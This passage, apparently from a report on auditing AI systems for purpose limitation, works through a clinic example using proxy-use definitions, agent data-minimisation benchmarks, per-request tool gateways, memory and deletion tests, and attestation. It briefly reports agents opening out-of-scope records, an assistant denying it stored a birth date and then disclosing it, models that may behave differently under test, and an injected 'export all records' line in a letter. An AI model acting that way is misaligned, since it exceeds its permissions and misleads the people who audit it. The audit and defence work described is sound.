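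The auditing algorithm takes the model and the log as inputs. It first checks that each logged action was worth more than doing nothing. It then solves the model twice, once normally and once with a penalty on every alternative to the logged actions, large enough that the best plan has to repeat them. If the second solution has a lower value than the first, no best plan could have produced the log.

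The method fails when one action fits two purposes. Suppose the X-ray was unclear, and the doctor sent the record and then made a diagnosis, as the best plan for treatment requires. If the auditor replaces the reward for a diagnosis with a reward of 9 for each referral, the same strategy is also a best plan for profit. The doctor has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". If the rule says he may act *only for* treatment, an audit can therefore prove that he broke it but not that he followed it. If the rule says he must *not* act *for* profit, an audit can prove only compliance, and only when no profit-seeking plan fits the log.

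The clinic has the same difficulty. The log would show the same late follow-up date whether the date was chosen for good hearing care, since patients need time to get used to a hearing aid, or to avoid the birth.

Pursuing two purposes at once causes a further problem. In another of their examples, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive if he had only one of them, but he has to fly to make both. An obvious test of a flight's purpose is whether he would still have taken it without the meeting or without the lecture. He would have driven in either case, so by that test both flights are for both purposes, and the lecture's organisers would be paying for a flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem unsolved. They also acknowledge that people rarely find the best plan, so the audit will flag some honest mistakes.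 A language model that plans badly would presumably cause the same false alarms.

### Using information as seeing a distinction

An auditor who reads the clinic's logs can see that the assistant opened the list of medicines, but not which conclusions it drew. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extended their method to this problem in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*. On their account, using information means drawing a distinction based on it, so a system that ignores pregnancy must plan as if it could not tell apart two records that differ only in whether the patient is pregnant.

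Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender. It has three adverts. The first is worth 9 when shown to a woman and 3 when shown to a man, the third is worth the reverse, and the second is worth 7 for everyone. Looking up the visitor's gender takes one step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the right advert is then worth 8.1. That is more than 7, so a network free to use gender would look it up. If half the visitors are women, a network that has to ignore gender can expect only 6 from the first or third advert, so its best plan is to show everyone the second.

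This leads to two definitions of compliance. The "cognitive" definition requires the network to have chosen its plan while simulating ignorance of gender, while the "behaviorist" definition requires only that its behaviour match such a plan. A network that shows everyone the second advert because the advertiser pays a kickback meets the behaviorist definition but not the cognitive one. Logs can only support a claim of behaviorist compliance. If the network's behaviour doesn't match such a plan, it may have used gender, but it may also have pursued another purpose, worked from a different model of its visitors or planned badly.

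### Proxy use

An auditor may be able to inspect the steps inside a program, which isn't possible with a doctor's reasoning. Datta and colleagues rely on this to define *proxy use*. They split a program into one step and the rest, which takes the step's result as an input, so that the two parts together are equivalent to the original program. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute if it can be split so that the step's result is closely associated with the attribute and also influences the final output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a legal framework for challenging algorithms, treats these two elements separately, calling the association "proxy capacity" and the influence "proxy use".

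If X is the result of the step and Z is the attribute, the association is

1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about the step's result, X, for someone who knows the attribute, Z. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty left about the attribute for someone who knows the result, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The association is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

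A step can identify pregnant customers accurately and still have a low association with pregnancy. If half the customers are pregnant and the step classifies 90% of customers correctly, with equally many false positives and false negatives, the association is about 0.36. At 75% accuracy it is about 0.10, the threshold that Datta and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

The formula requires the proxy and the attribute to predict each other, so that it picks out the step that isolates the attribute and ignores richer data that merely contain it. Without this requirement, almost every program that reads a purchase history would count as using pregnancy status, since the history as a whole can predict it. Tschantz objects that the requirement can give odd results. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a person's locker predicts their sex but not the reverse, so the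 locker is not a perfect proxy. Datta and colleagues told him that the proxy is the changing room, which a program can compute from the locker.

Influence measures how often the step matters. In symbols, it is the probability that

p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))

where p₁ is the step, p₂ is the rest of the program, and x and x′ are two people drawn at random. In practice, an auditor takes one person's data, replaces only the step's result with the result for someone else, and sees whether the output changes.

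This average can hide a serious effect on a small group. If 1 patient in 100 is pregnant, two random patients differ in pregnancy status only about 2% of the time. An assistant that postponed every pregnant patient's appointment would then have an influence of about 0.02, well below the 0.1 that Datta and colleagues used in the same experiment. This is why the clinic's claim counts changes among pregnant patients.

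### Four versions of the Target program

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with four programs that a retailer such as Target could use to advertise baby products. Suppose that half of the customers are pregnant and that each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Pregnant customers buy either vitamins or unscented lotion, and the others buy either alcohol or camping gear.

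The first program reads pregnancy status from the retailer's pharmacy records and sends adverts to pregnant customers. The second does not read those records and sends adverts to anyone who buys the vitamins or the lotion. Both programs have proxy use, with an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5.

The third program sends adverts to buyers of the vitamins or the camping gear. It could have inferred pregnancy from the same data, but its selection is unrelated to pregnancy, so Datta and colleagues class it as not using pregnancy status. This holds under their strict definition, which requires a perfect proxy. With a looser threshold, the classification depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If the program checks for the vitamins in a separate step, that step has an association of about 0.21 and an influence of about 0.31, so a threshold of 0.1 for each would flag it.

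The fourth program, the masked case, uses the vitamins and the lotion to work out whether a customer is pregnant, then combines the answer with whether she is "engaged", meaning she looks at the retailer's adverts. Half of the customers are engaged, independently of pregnancy.

| | Engaged | Not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | Advert | No advert |
| Not pregnant | No advert | Advert |

Half of the pregnant customers get the baby advert, and so do half of the others, so you can't tell who is pregnant from who received it. H(X|Z) and H(Z|X) are both 1 bit and H(X,Z) is 2 bits, so the association between the output and pregnancy is 1 − 2/2 = 0. But the adverts sent to unengaged customers are a disguise, since those customers never look at them, and everyone who does see a baby advert is pregnant.

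The inner step reveals that the program uses information about pregnancy to decide on the advert. The step's result matches pregnancy perfectly, so its association is 1. If an auditor swaps in another customer's result, the value changes half the time, and every change reverses the decision, so the step's influence is 0.5.

An auditor without access to the code could also expose the scheme by splitting the customers by engagement. Among engaged customers, the advert goes to all the pregnant ones and nobody else. But the auditor would have to know to split them by engagement. With 200 recorded traits, there are 19,900 pairs to check as well as the traits themselves, and some of the resulting groups will show an association by chance.

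### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The masked case might suggest that an auditor merely needs a cleverer test of inputs and outputs. Datta and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. Their Theorem 1 concerns definitions of proxy use that depend only on a program's input-output behaviour and the population it runs on. No such definition can have all four of these properties:

- *Explicit use*: if the attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, the program uses the attribute.
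- *Preprocessing*: if the program uses the attribute, it still does after someone replaces an input with a calculation that always gives the same value from the other inputs.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference to the verdict.
- *Independence*: if the inputs carry no information about the attribute, the program does not use it.

The proof uses two unrelated variables, each recorded as 0 or 1. Z is pregnancy and X is a fair coin flip. Let Y be 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match. A program receives Y and Z and outputs 1 when Y and Z differ and 0 when they match. Changing Z while Y stays fixed changes the output, so by explicit use the program uses pregnancy. By the dummy property, it still does if X is added as an input that it ignores. Since X and Z always determine Y, the preprocessing property implies that the program still uses pregnancy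 if it calculates Y from them instead of receiving it.

But the program now compares X with Z and then compares the result with Z again. The two comparisons cancel, so the output is X. Since Z has no effect, the dummy property lets us remove it, which leaves a program that copies an unrelated coin flip. The first three properties imply that this program uses pregnancy, which contradicts independence.

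Datta and colleagues responded by defining proxy use in terms of the program's text, and their definition satisfies versions of the four properties adapted to it. As a result, two programs with identical behaviour can be classified differently. A program that compares with Z twice has proxy use, while one that just outputs X has none, although pregnancy never affects the output of either. Classifying the first program this way seems harsh, but it gives an auditor a specific step to ask about. The definition also makes the assumption of an honest vendor more important, because a vendor could spread a proxy across many steps without changing the program's behaviour.

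The search algorithm goes through every expression in the program, calculates its association and influence, and reports those above both thresholds. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that predicted income from census records of about 48,000 adults, with marital status as the protected attribute. Marital status was not an input, but the tree relied on a "relationship" field that was nearly the same thing. After they removed that field and retrained the tree, it combined age, sex and investment losses into a new proxy, which a check of the input list would have missed.

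### Which proxy uses are acceptable

The algorithm finds proxy uses but cannot determine which are wrong. In another experiment, a model predicted which school students were likely to get poor grades, and the protected attribute was alcohol consumption. The algorithm flagged the model's use of low study time as a proxy for drinking. Datta and colleagues judged this acceptable because study time obviously matters to grades, whatever its connection with drinking. They were more worried by a model for targeting contraceptive adverts in Indonesia, in which low education served as a proxy for religion.

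Their definition therefore includes a human decision, which they call a "normative judgment oracle". A program violates "use privacy" only if it has a proxy use that the oracle rejects. They suggest that in a large company the oracle could be a compliance team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

Tschantz shows why a better formula would not remove the need to word the claim carefully. A program that predicts sickle-cell anaemia relies on a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The test result is associated with race, yet it would be strange to say that the program uses race. Some authors add the condition that the proxy must be useful *because of* its association with the attribute. That would help the clinic with nausea tablets, which suggest pregnancy but can also affect tests of balance. It would be fine for the summary to mention the tablets because they affect the tests, but the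 association and influence scores would be the same if it mentioned them because they suggest pregnancy.

After surveying definitions of proxy use, Tschantz concluded that any precise definition will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. This is a good objection to treating proxy use as a general test of wrongdoing. It matters less to an auditor who has a stated purpose and only needs a list of steps to compare with it. The clinic should still record who approved each proxy use and why, since approval by its own staff does not establish that the use is legally compatible with the original purpose.

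The people whose data the system uses may also have a view. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own conversations. Participants chose about half of the inferences, and the tool chose others that it rated as sensitive.

Participants were generally more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Accuracy did not guarantee acceptance. Of the 166 inferences that participants considered accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to know. They reacted worst to the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.74.

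Who would use the inference, and for what, made a large difference:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose adverts | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Each question paired one recipient with one use, so we cannot tell from the study which mattered more. Participants also objected when the system drew lasting conclusions from text they had supplied for a single task, such as a job description one of them had pasted in. This objection is close to the idea behind purpose limitation.

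The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and people who agree to have their chat histories analysed are probably more relaxed about inferences than most. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how patients would react to a hospital's software. But they suggest that a survey should specify the task and the recipient, as the claim does, rather than ask whether people accept "inferences about pregnancy" in general.

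### Why the method does not carry over to large networks

Datta and colleagues built their tool for decision trees, linear models and similar programs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so the number of steps to check grows in proportion to its size. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, and any group of terms in the sum could be a proxy. A model with 30 terms has about a billion such groups. A neural network can in principle be written in the same form, but Datta and colleagues say the resulting program would be prohibitively large.

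A network may also spread an attribute over hundreds of numbers, each of which is only weakly associated with it and has little effect alone. The tool examines single expressions, so it can miss a proxy that exists only in a combination of them. Examining the whole hidden state at once does not solve this, because the association score is lower when a step carries a lot of other information. If half of the customers are pregnant and a step has 1,024 equally common results, each of which reveals with certainty whether a customer is pregnant, the association is only 0.1. A hidden state can take far more values than that, so its score would be close to 0 even if a probe could read pregnancy from it perfectly.

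Influence also needs a new definition when the output is text. A language model may word a summary differently after almost any change to its hidden states, or even when it runs twice on the same record, so the test "the output changed" is too easily met. The clinic would have to choose something it can measure, such as the proposed date or whether the summary mentions nausea tablets.

Both halves of the definition still apply to a large network, but auditors have to test them with other tools. A probe can show whether a hidden state contains the attribute. Removing that information from the hidden state, which is called *erasure*, can show whether the output depends on it.

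## Limiting what enters the system, what leaves it and what it keeps

An auditor can check what a system opens, what it can output and what it stores without looking inside the model. It makes sense to start with these checks because each limit reduces what later tests have to show. If the clinic's assistant cannot open the maternity unit's files, nobody has to test what it would do with them. If it can only choose one of four follow-up dates, the auditor has four outputs to compare instead of every possible paragraph. If it keeps nothing between appointments, the auditor doesn't have to test long sequences of appointments.

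### What agents open

An auditor checking data minimisation needs a list of what the task requires and a log of what the system opened. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 1,182 invented tasks in 16 domains, including healthcare, finance and retail. The minimum scope for each task, fixed before any model ran, included only the files and fields the agent needed to complete the task correctly, so it excluded information that would only confirm an answer. Every task could be completed within scope, and no attacker tried to make the agent go outside it.

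One task requires a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The agent can request those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. Requesting the whole record counts as a violation, even if the agent never mentions the address.

The ten agents ran on models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families, all older than today's leading models. Every agent opened out-of-scope data in some cases. The table gives percentages for six agents, and the other four ranged from 15.99% to 27.75%.

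| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with out-of-scope data | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48 | 6.77 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.32 | 10.58 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61 | 29.44 | 16.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70 | 20.56 | 11.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03 | 48.22 | 36.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46 | 51.95 | not tested |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to open more than they needed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Among completed tasks alone, violation rates still ranged from 7.61% to 53.91%, so giving up early does not fully explain the weaker agents' lower rates. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half its violation rate, so a capable agent can avoid many of these violations.

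The privacy instruction listed protected categories, such as health and financial records, and told the agent never to expose them without authorisation. It reduced violations by less than half for each of the five agents that received it. Confidentiality notices inside the data were no more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues questioned the agents afterwards, five of the ten disclosed sensitive facts at least three percentage points more often for the 44 tasks with such a notice than for the other tasks. That comparison is weak because the 44 tasks differed from the rest in other ways.

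In one group of cases, an agent retrieves data that supports a sensitive inference. For example, a shop's agent has to report a customer's loyalty points and whether her orders have arrived, but it also retrieves her individual purchases, which include prenatal vitamins, maternity clothes and baby furniture. The word "pregnant" appears nowhere in the data, so Zhang and colleagues count the retrieval of those purchases as the violation. If the task had required the list of purchases, inferring that she was pregnant would not have violated the acquisition limit.

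The clinic is in that position, since the audiologist needs the list of medicines. *PrivacyPeek* also gives some idea of how often an acquisition audit would miss a problem. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question about the sensitive fact. In about 13% of cases, averaged over the ten agents, the answer disclosed the fact although the log showed no out-of-scope data. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may have been inferences from data the agent was allowed to open.

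### Permission for one request at a time

If instructions to the agent don't work well enough, the clinic can enforce the limit in the software that controls the agent's tools. This is difficult because an agent usually has the same permissions for all its work. It may need to export records for a monthly report, but it shouldn't be able to export them when an audiologist asks for a summary.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that issues a short-lived certificate for each request. For the audiologist's request, the certificate might allow the assistant to read one patient's hearing tests and medicines until the end of the appointment. The gateway hides every tool the certificate does not cover and checks each call before running it, including which records the call would access. It grants permissions based only on the user's message.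 If an attached letter contains "export all records", the assistant may read those words but gains no permission to export anything.

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate can never permit more than the assistant's standing permissions allow, even if the program that writes it makes a mistake. They cannot prove that it permits only what the user asked for, because that depends on reading the request correctly. In 306 trials in which language models wrote the certificates and chose the tools, the gateway carried out no unsafe action. But it accepted unsafe drafts in 9% to 27% of the trials designed to provoke one, depending on the model, and a person would still have to catch those drafts. In a later reanalysis, stricter rules for interpreting requests eliminated them but substantially reduced the amount of useful work done.

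The trials used invented tasks, and Zhu and Wang wrote the correct certificates themselves. The gateway is probably most useful to an auditor for its records, which show the request, the certificate and every call. The auditor can see both what the assistant could open and what it did open. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the workflow's owner set the limits with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. At the clinic, an audiologist could decide which medicines are relevant to hearing.

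Another approach, *information-flow control*, labels each piece of data with restrictions, and anything computed from that data inherits the label. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of ways to protect privacy in agents, recommends information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. It was the only mechanism in the survey's comparison that covered both leaks from combining sources and inferences across sessions. However, labels cannot show which facts a language model relied on. If the assistant reads the list of medicines, a cautious system has to put the list's label on everything the assistant then writes, even an unrelated follow-up date.

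### Data that only one model can read

Permissions stop working once somebody copies the data. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to keep copied data usable only by one approved model by adding noise that barely affects that model.

A neural network usually begins by multiplying its input x by a grid of numbers W. Some changes to the input hardly affect the result. If δ is such a change, then

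W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ ≈ Wx

so the approved model continues almost as if nothing had happened. Wang and colleagues find these directions with a standard decomposition of W and add a large amount of random noise along them. Another model's first layer has different insensitive directions, so the noise swamps its input. In a test on photographs, the approved model's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while the other models dropped to about 0.1%.

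A hospital could use this method to send scans to a diagnostic service while making stolen copies much less useful to an insurer's model. The hospital would need access to the approved model's first layer, which a vendor may not want to give. The restriction is also looser than the title suggests, because retraining a model can leave its first layer unchanged. The retrained model could then use the encoded scans just as well, even if its new task were to estimate a patient's race. Nor does the method limit what the approved model infers from a scan, since that model receives almost exactly the information it had before.

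### Structured transparency

An inspector sometimes needs the answer to a question without the data behind it. A bomb-sniffing dog provides this at an airport, since it can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the dog as an example of *structured transparency*, which means enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. They divide the problem into five parts, which for the clinic would be:

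- *Input privacy*: the vendor can process a patient's record without reading it.
- *Output privacy*: someone who receives the summary cannot work out other facts in the record.
- *Input verification*: the audiologist can confirm that the record came from the hospital.
- *Output verification*: the audiologist can confirm that the agreed program produced the summary.
- *Flow governance*: nobody can change these arrangements without the agreement of those entitled to a say.

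The clinic's list of medicines shows the assistant folic acid when it needs only the drugs that damage hearing. Trask and colleagues call this a *bundling problem*. A driving licence has the same problem when it shows a barman a customer's address as well as her age. A small program could read the full list and pass on only the drugs on an agreed list. The language model would then never receive the folic acid, and the auditor could read the program line by line. This works only if the hearing-related drugs do not suggest pregnancy and the audiologist can do without the rest.

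Some encryption methods let a vendor compute on records that it cannot read, which protects patients from curious staff and thieves. But the program still computes the same result, so encryption doesn't limit what it uses the records for. If the assistant would choose a later date for a pregnant patient from a readable record, it will choose the same date from an encrypted one.

Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for restricting the output. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would convince them could also reveal its design. An *information barrier* is a sealed device containing a detector and a computer. It measures the object, compares the results with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. Both sides need to examine the device beforehand, so that the host country can trust it not to leak the measurements and the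 inspectors can trust it not to pass every object. Trask and colleagues note that researchers in this field have begun to use ideas from cryptography.

The comparison with AI is limited because both countries can read the criteria in a warhead detector, whereas nobody wrote down the criteria by which a language model chooses a date. Putting the clinic's assistant in a sealed box would keep the patient's record from the receptionist, but the assistant's answer could still depend on the pregnancy.

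### How much an output can carry

An auditor can calculate the most information an output could reveal, which is log₂ N bits if there are N possible outputs.

| Output | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 bit |
| One of four follow-up dates | 2 bits |
| Any of 60 working days | about 5.9 bits |
| 500 yes/no answers | 500 bits |
| 200 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary | about 3,100 bits |

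*Tokens* are the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Each token chosen from 50,000 options carries at most 15.6 bits, so a 200-token summary carries at most about 3,100 bits. Real summaries carry far less, because most sequences of 200 tokens are nonsense, but the maximum holds whatever the model does.

This kind of limit protects long secrets well. Specifying a list of ten medicines chosen from a thousand takes about 78 bits if every list is equally likely. A choice among four dates conveys at most 2 bits, which is too few to reveal the whole list, but 200 tokens could encode about forty such lists.

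Limiting the size of an AI system's output gives almost no protection to a short secret. Revealing whether a patient is pregnant takes at most 1 bit, and an average of about 0.08 bits per patient when only 1 in 100 is pregnant. Any output that can answer a useful question can carry that much information. Even an assistant that could only reply "within three months" or "later" could choose its reply based on whether the patient is pregnant.

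The auditor also has to count every output. Someone who asks 500 yes/no questions about the same patient may receive 500 bits, and the assistant's response time can carry information too. Free text is particularly hard to filter because ordinary wording can contain traces of a secret that a reader would not notice, as *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found. A short menu of permitted outputs avoids that difficulty and gives later tests something definite to compare.

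### What the system keeps

A language model's *context* is the text available to it while it works, such as the audiologist's request and the patient's record. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not normally change during use. So if the clinic deletes the context, any saved memories and any copies in the logs, the system keeps nothing about the patient, unless the vendor has used her data for training.

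Deletion would prevent the maternity-leave letter described in the first section, in which an inference from one appointment surfaced three months later. It would not change a date the assistant had already chosen, remove a summary from the front desk, or stop the assistant from making the same inference the next time it opened the same list of medicines.

A system with a memory can accumulate inferences quickly. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked what models stored about two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes by the last round, compared with 27 for the older GPT-4o-mini. The models were all told to retain earlier attributes, so the totals are probably higher than in ordinary use, and the difference between models is more informative. *PriMobiBench* (2026) found that models that operate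 mobile phones also inferred more about users as similar interactions accumulated.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models use stored facts only where appropriate. It created ten invented people, each with about 147 personal facts, and asked models to write messages for them, for example to a landlord, a doctor or a bank. The model saw all the facts every time. GPT-5 judged which facts each message needed and which would be inappropriate, answering in turn as people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy. *CIMemories* used only the judgements on which all three personas agreed.

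Each model wrote each message five times, and the test measured the share of facts that it revealed at least once where it should not have. For example, one message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. The share ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o may have done well partly by writing less, since it included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed, the lowest share of the eight models.

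GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. Some increase is inevitable with this measure. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, that comes to 33% after 40 messages. A clinic that promises "at most 1 in 100" should therefore say whether that limit applies to each message or to each patient.

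More cautious instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it omit more of the information the messages needed. Removing irrelevant facts from memory worked better. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and added inappropriate ones, violations rose steadily and the messages became no more complete. This supports giving the assistant a separate memory for each task, or none.

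*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises *CIMemories* for having many missing labels and some memories that make sense only alongside others. Many of the labels are probably missing because disputed cases were left out, but the gaps still make the results harder to reproduce. For purpose limitation, a more important problem is that the benchmark counts a fact only when the message states it explicitly and in full. It would miss a hint that a patient is pregnant, or an appointment moved because of the pregnancy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training on harmless data made models worse at keeping stored facts out of the wrong messages, so the clinic should rerun the benchmark whenever the vendor changes the model.

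An auditor also cannot assume that the delete button works. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They opened accounts for two invented people, disclosed up to 83 personal details in ordinary conversations and then tried to retrieve those details from the assistants. On average, the user-visible memory pages showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. When asked directly, Copilot denied having one user's date of birth in memory, but it disclosed the date in response to a more manipulative request.

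Jarin and colleagues then deleted all the chats and memories and waited 48 hours. All five assistants disclosed much less than before, but each still disclosed something, including details about health. The invented details were deliberately unusual, so most of the disclosures were probably not guesses. The clinic could test its own assistant the same way by planting a few odd facts in a test record, deleting them and then asking for them in several ways. As with other extraction attempts, failing to retrieve the facts would not prove that they were gone.

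### Proving which program ran

All these limits depend on the vendor running the system it describes. The clinic's claim in the previous section was based on the assumption that the vendor uses the same version for patients as it supplied for testing. *Attestation* can provide evidence for part of that assumption. A secure chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and the model's weights, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The clinic compares this fingerprint with that of the version the auditor tested. If the vendor has changed even one weight, the fingerprints will not match.

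*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public register of audited models, so that people affected by a prediction could verify that it came from one of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes enclosing AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that checks and signs claims about what the chips do. Simpler secure hardware is already on sale, but the paper acknowledges that its own plan, which is aimed at agreements between states, needs considerable engineering.

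For the clinic, attestation could show that the vendor ran the approved model behind the approved gateway, with a program that wipes the context after each appointment. It would not show what the model infers, because the fingerprint only identifies the weights. A model that relies on pregnancy to choose dates would also have a valid fingerprint. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues write that the hardware they propose could prove that a model took a particular test, but that designing a test that a developer cannot train the model to cheat on remains "a very difficult open problem".

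Suppose the clinic adopts all these limits. The assistant opens only the patient's hearing tests and medicines, chooses one of four dates, keeps no memory of the appointment and runs on attested hardware. If the audiologist needs her full list of medicines, the assistant can still infer from it that she is pregnant and choose the latest date for that reason. The logs would show only permitted inputs and a permitted date.

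## Testing what the model is able to infer

The clinic could first test whether the assistant can infer a pregnancy. In a *capability evaluation*, a tester asks a model directly for an attribute and gives it as much help as possible to answer correctly. A model that cannot infer that a patient is pregnant cannot use her pregnancy to choose an appointment date. Being able to infer it does not show that the model uses it, just as an audiologist may realise from a patient's list of medicines that she is pregnant and still book her next appointment by the usual rule.

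A capability evaluation can therefore clear a system only by showing that it can't make the inference, which is realistic for a narrow model. Suppose a small network chooses the follow-up date from the patient's age and hearing tests alone. The clinic could retrain the network to predict pregnancy. If it did no better than a guess from age, that would be good evidence that the network can't infer pregnancy and so can't act on it. Even narrow models need the test, since some networks can detect a patient's race from chest X-rays.

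A general language model will rarely pass this test. Because it has learned from a vast amount of medical text, it will connect folic acid and nausea tablets with pregnancy when asked. The clinic would know after a minute's work that it needs other evidence about what the assistant does with the inference.

### Running the test

The test inputs should resemble those the system will handle. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had one model play people seeking support from a chatbot, using profiles from an American health survey. A second model then tried to infer 21 attributes from each of the 240 conversations. It found evidence about nine attributes on average, almost the same number as in transcripts of real counselling sessions, but the attributes differed. It made a guess about the severity of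 depression in 27% of the real sessions and 86% of the invented ones. It made a guess about pregnancy status in 28% of the real sessions and none of the invented ones, so a tester who relied on the invented conversations would have had no guesses about pregnancy to score.

Next, the tester removes every explicit mention of the attribute, because otherwise the model could read the attribute without having to infer it. The tester will miss some mentions. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a prompt in which the model rates its certainty on a scale from an indirect clue to clear evidence in the text. A high rating on a supposedly clean record is a good reason to reread it.

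The tester then asks for the attribute and, if the answers are poor, tries better prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines an inference attack as a search for the model and prompt with the highest accuracy. The clinic has only one model to test, so its version would be

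ability(M) = max over P of accuracy(M, P)

where M is the model and P is any combination of prompt, examples and fine-tuning. Nobody can try them all, so the best score so far is only a lower bound. A score of 60% shows that the model can reach 60%, but not that 80% is beyond it. A model may also score below its true ability, for example because its training taught it to refuse such questions or because it behaves differently during tests.

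Fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by teaching the model an inference it could not make before. The clinic could check for this, as Song and Shmatikov did, by training a fresh model, such as a simple classifier, on the same examples and considering only the difference in performance between the two models.

Accuracy can be misleading when the attribute is rare. If 1 patient in 100 is pregnant, a model that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time, so the tester should report the AUC or use equal numbers of pregnant and other patients. But a good score on a balanced sample can hide how many false positives the model would produce in practice. Suppose the model recognises 90% of pregnant patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 10 are pregnant, it would flag 9 who are pregnant and 99 who are not.

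### Baselines and people

A score means little unless the tester also knows the *floor*, which is how well the attribute can be predicted from simple features of the input, without the model. For example, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested a language model on chat histories that contained no explicit self-description. It compared the model with two baselines, one that always gave the most common answer and one that used a standard classifier on features of the text. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a category's members that a method finds with how often it is right when it names that category.

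| Attribute | Most common answer | Standard classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model predicted age better than always guessing the most common answer would, but only slightly better than the classifier did. For country, the model clearly inferred something that the classifier missed. For a typical user, it needed only the first 5% of the chat history to infer gender and country, but 70% to infer age.

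Comparing the assistant with people tests whether staff who review its work would notice what it can infer, and often they would not. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) had six models infer 12 attributes from invented social media profiles containing text and images, and found them faster and significantly more accurate than human judges.

### Text and photographs

Researchers tried to identify authors' characteristics from their writing long before language models existed. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models made this more accurate and possible on a large scale. The 2023 study by Staab and colleagues established this, and many later tests use its method.

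In the invented mental health conversations, Wang and colleagues found that the model's first guess was correct 76.5% of the time. It offered guesses for only 43% of the attributes, so it recovered about a third of each profile. Its accuracy rose to 94.3% when any of three guesses could count, but that figure overstates how well the model can infer the attributes. One attribute, a scale of psychological distress, had only three levels, so three guesses would nearly always include the right one. For a yes/no attribute such as pregnancy, only the first guess is informative.

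Average accuracy can also hide a reliance on stereotypes. Older people tend to write more formally, so a model that equates formal writing with age will do well on ordinary text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used texts whose style contradicted the stereotype, and six leading models misjudged the writers' ages. The clinic's test should likewise include patients who take folic acid for anaemia, to detect a model that simply equates folic acid with pregnancy.

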